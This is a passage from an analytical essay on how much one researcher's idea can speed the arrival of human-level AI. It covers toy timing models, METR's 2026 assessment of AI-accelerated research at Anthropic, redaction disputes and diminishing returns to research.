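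Five people from the interviewers' own network are a very small sample, and Forethought says they probably represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also judged the effect of adding workers of the same ability, not the effect of one person with an unusual insight. Still, Hassabis agreed in April 2026 that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻.

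Some important ideas have been inexpensive to demonstrate. Google's researchers trained the larger model in the original transformer paper in three and a half days, on one machine with eight chips. They chose translation, where a small model could already beat the best systems. An idea whose benefits appear at small scale can spread quickly, even if its inventor has little money. Byrnes's method would also be inexpensive to demonstrate if he is right that it needs little compute.

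### How far would the finish date move?

A simple model shows when an efficiency gain changes the date. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how far away the goal is. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that human-level AI needs a thousand times as much as today. Without any special idea, this takes three years:

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

Now a researcher finds a method worth a factor of ten. Growth has to supply only the remaining factor of 100, so the machine arrives in two years. The time saved looks like one year, but it depends on when somebody else would have found the same method:

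| When others would find it | Arrival without the researcher | Arrival with the researcher | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | Year 2 | Year 2 | None |
| After 2½ years | Year 2½ | Year 2 | Half a year |
| After 3 years or more, or never | Year 3 | Year 2 | One year |

If others find the method after eighteen months, they have it by year 2, when growth has supplied the factor of 100. If they take two and a half years, growth alone has by then supplied a factor of about 316, so the method takes the total past 1,000 and the machine arrives as soon as they find it.

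The researcher matters less if the goal is further away. If human-level AI needs a million times today's effective compute, it is six years away without the method and five with it. Without the researcher, others would have five years to find the method before human-level AI was delayed. Given how often ideas are rediscovered in a crowded field, somebody probably would find it in that time.

The calculation changes for an enabling idea, because growth in compute can't replace it. In this example, the machine still needs a thousandfold increase in compute, but it also needs an idea that saves no compute. If a researcher finds the idea today, the machine arrives in year 3, when the compute is ready. If others would have found it in year 8, the researcher saves five years. If others would have found it in year 2, the researcher saves nothing, because the machine would still have had to wait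 until year 3 for the compute.

That last result assumes that people can use the idea at once. It changes if turning the idea into a working system takes two years. Others who find the idea in year 2 will then not finish until year 4, while the researcher's version is ready by year 3. The researcher saves a year, even though the others had the idea before they had enough compute.

An idea can also save time by making everything after it go faster. Suppose a discovery gives no immediate gain but speeds up research, or attracts so much money, that effective compute grows thirtyfold a year instead of tenfold. If this starts today, the thousandfold increase takes:

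ln 1,000 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 2.03 years

If others would make the same discovery a year from now, the first year brings a factor of 10 and the remaining factor of 100 takes another 1.35 years, for a total of 2.35 years. The researcher therefore saves about four months. A one-year lead on an ordinary efficiency gain would have saved no time, but here each month of the lead saves some because faster growth starts sooner.

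ChatGPT may be an example. OpenAI had published the main training method months before it released the chatbot in November 2022, but the product's popularity persuaded investors to pay for far more chips. Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it to the general public. If Google or someone else would have set off the same rush of investment a year later, OpenAI's contribution was about four months under the assumptions above.

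## What changes when AI systems help to find the ideas?

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them. They write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If this speeds up the whole field, human-level AI may arrive sooner, but any one person's idea may bring it forward by less.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

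METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model ability.

| What METR or Anthropic estimated | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
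| The same models, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The choice of method matters a lot, because progress 1.9 times as fast means Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year, while 1.1 times as fast means it hardly sped up.

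METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's trend the better guide. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate progress on ordinary work because its tasks are easy to check.

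METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Outsiders may therefore notice an acceleration several months late.

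### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

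A new research idea could also have caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree may have started it, but that none of them can explain why it has lasted. This argument isn't very convincing for a breakthrough. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which had by then existed for a year and a half. One idea can evidently sustain faster progress for longer than the year that METR studied. METR may have had better grounds for its 80%, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

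Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

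The polls and METR's estimate could both be roughly right. The AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed in 2024 thought that 900 times as much thinking, without extra compute, would speed up progress by 2 to 20 times. If each doubling of effort helps by the same proportion, a 12-fold increase should speed progress up by:

2^(ln 12 ÷ ln 900) ≈ 1.3 times, to 20^(ln 12 ÷ ln 900) ≈ 3 times

METR gives the same range. The match is partly luck, since both the polls and the interviews are weak evidence, but it shows how people could feel far more productive while their company progresses only twice as fast.

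Another clue is that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the increase still implies that each researcher's output has more than doubled, provided that the code is as good as before.

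His argument is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double the time they spend on other work, and so finish twice as many projects with twice as much code. Eight times as much code means that the proportions are not fixed. Researchers might, for instance, run many versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, eight times the code and the same amount of other work gives:

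√8 ≈ 2.8 times the output

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and a lot of unnecessary code would produce the same statistic. One reader of Kwa's post said they could now test more product ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. If AI research is like that, coding agents help people much more with testing ideas than with coming up with good ones.

Other surveys suggest smaller gains. In a spring survey by METR (2026), people's median estimate was that AI tools made them work three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

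### Anthropic's threshold and its redactions

Under its safety policy, Anthropic plans to take stronger precautions once AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

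METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. The data are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the dispute is mostly about how cautious Anthropic should have been.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. Five days later, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released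 model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The declaration therefore relies partly on a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

Outsiders cannot properly check that measurement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

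If he is right, Anthropic knows something useful that its rivals don't know but could use soon after reading about it. This fits the evidence that AI companies can copy a method within months once they know it works. It is weaker evidence that the ideas are rare, because a company loses almost nothing by redacting a document, and Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public, so it had good reason to remove anything that might help a competitor even slightly.

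Some of the hidden data would help estimate the value of one researcher. Thezvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which includes the "attribution of progress to specific staff". Anthropic apparently has at least some record of who was responsible for its progress. We couldn't tell from such a record how soon a colleague or rival would have done the same work, but using it would be better than guessing from salaries.

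### Can AI do original research?

Most of the acceleration METR describes comes from AI helping people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work by AI was not yet the main source of progress, though there were signs that it would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a small experiment from July 2026. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

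Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers people submit. Anthropic has also trained better models since. Still, the pattern is plausible, because an agent can check whether its program runs but has no automatic test for whether a finding is interesting or whether the experiment answers the question.

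AI does better where somebody has already stated the problem and others can check the answer. Rodriguez mentions that AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. METR's estimate is also about well-specified tasks, so progress in choosing what to work on could be much slower. The writer Ramez Naam made a related objection in September in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's released models are a poor guide to Anthropic's unreleased ones, but his reading is a reason not to assume that higher benchmark scores mean better research.

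### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even if AI becomes a good researcher, progress may not keep accelerating, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first and each further step may take more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity, which is the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

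Teresa Fort and colleagues disagree about the cause. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), they followed American firms' patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. Firms' high-quality patenting showed little sign of a general decline, and the link between patents and growth was fairly stable. The part of growth unrelated to patents had weakened.

Their result depends on treating patents as ideas. A firm can split one invention into several patents, and patents may be getting less important in ways the usual quality measures miss. Bloom's method also has a weakness, because it counts anything that slows growth, such as weak competition, as a decline in ideas. But his approach is probably more relevant to AI, where the question is how much systems improve for a given amount of research, which a patent count doesn't measure.

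Whether progress speeds up depends on two rates: how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how quickly better AI adds to research. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes twelve months, and that each doubling also doubles the amount of research done per month. The later doublings then take:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
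|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, ideas are getting harder to find and progress still accelerates, because AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. The table also shows why the figure of 18 is less discouraging than it sounds. It built up over about 21 doublings, so each one took only slightly more research than the one before:

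18^(1/21) ≈ 1.15 times

If AI research gets harder at the same rate as chip design did, each doubling of a model's ability has to increase the amount of research by only 15% to offset the added difficulty. Nobody knows whether AI research resembles chip design in this respect. Doubling a model's ability also probably wouldn't double the amount of research, because experiments need compute as well as researchers.

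METR had expected diminishing returns to make a marked acceleration unlikely, but most of its staff on the project changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's data. They found no sign that a shortage of new methods, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But METR's understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the limits. One year of faster growth at one company is good reason to take continued acceleration seriously, but it is too little to show that AI's help will continue to more than offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

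### What this means for one researcher

With AI, a person can try more ideas alone. Kirgis's agents could not judge research well, but they did all the engineering, which often requires a team. Someone with an unusual idea can now build a small version without first persuading colleagues or an employer that it is worth their time. This helps most with ideas that other people consider unpromising. But anyone whose method works only in very large models still has to get access to enough compute.

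Rivals have the same tools, however. In the earlier example of twenty groups, each with a 5% yearly chance of finding an idea, the winner was about a year ahead on average. If AI doubles every group's chances, that lead shrinks to:

1 ÷ (19 × 0.10) ≈ 0.53 years, or a little over six months

Each group's chance of being first is still 5%. If only one group had the AI, its chance would nearly double, to 9.5%. AI may also bring new people into the search. If it added twenty groups, the winner's average lead would shrink to about three months.

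When a field moves twice as fast, a six-month lead covers as much progress as a one-year lead did before. The shorter lead may be worth just as much to the employer of the researcher who found the idea, but it brings human-level AI forward by less time.

The lead shrinks less for ideas that hardly anyone is looking for. In a field with only two groups, doubling each group's chance of finding the idea cuts the average lead from twenty years to ten, which is still long. AI might not even double the chances there. Models learn mostly from what people have written, so they may have the same blind spots as the field, like the assumption about the nucleus shared by the physicists who missed fission for four years. If everyone asks similar models what to try next, people will probably find obvious ideas sooner, but they may not find strange ones any sooner.

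Researchers also don't all have the same AI. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were mostly unreleased, so its researchers could use them months before anyone outside the company. An independent researcher in 2026 can do more than one could in 2020, but may be further behind the leading companies.

Those companies' decisions about when to use their models can also outweigh many individual ideas. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original training date or the 14-day wait. But if the delay is real, Anthropic loses about as much time as it would gain from two of the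 1.2-fold improvements that Amodei says AI companies find regularly.
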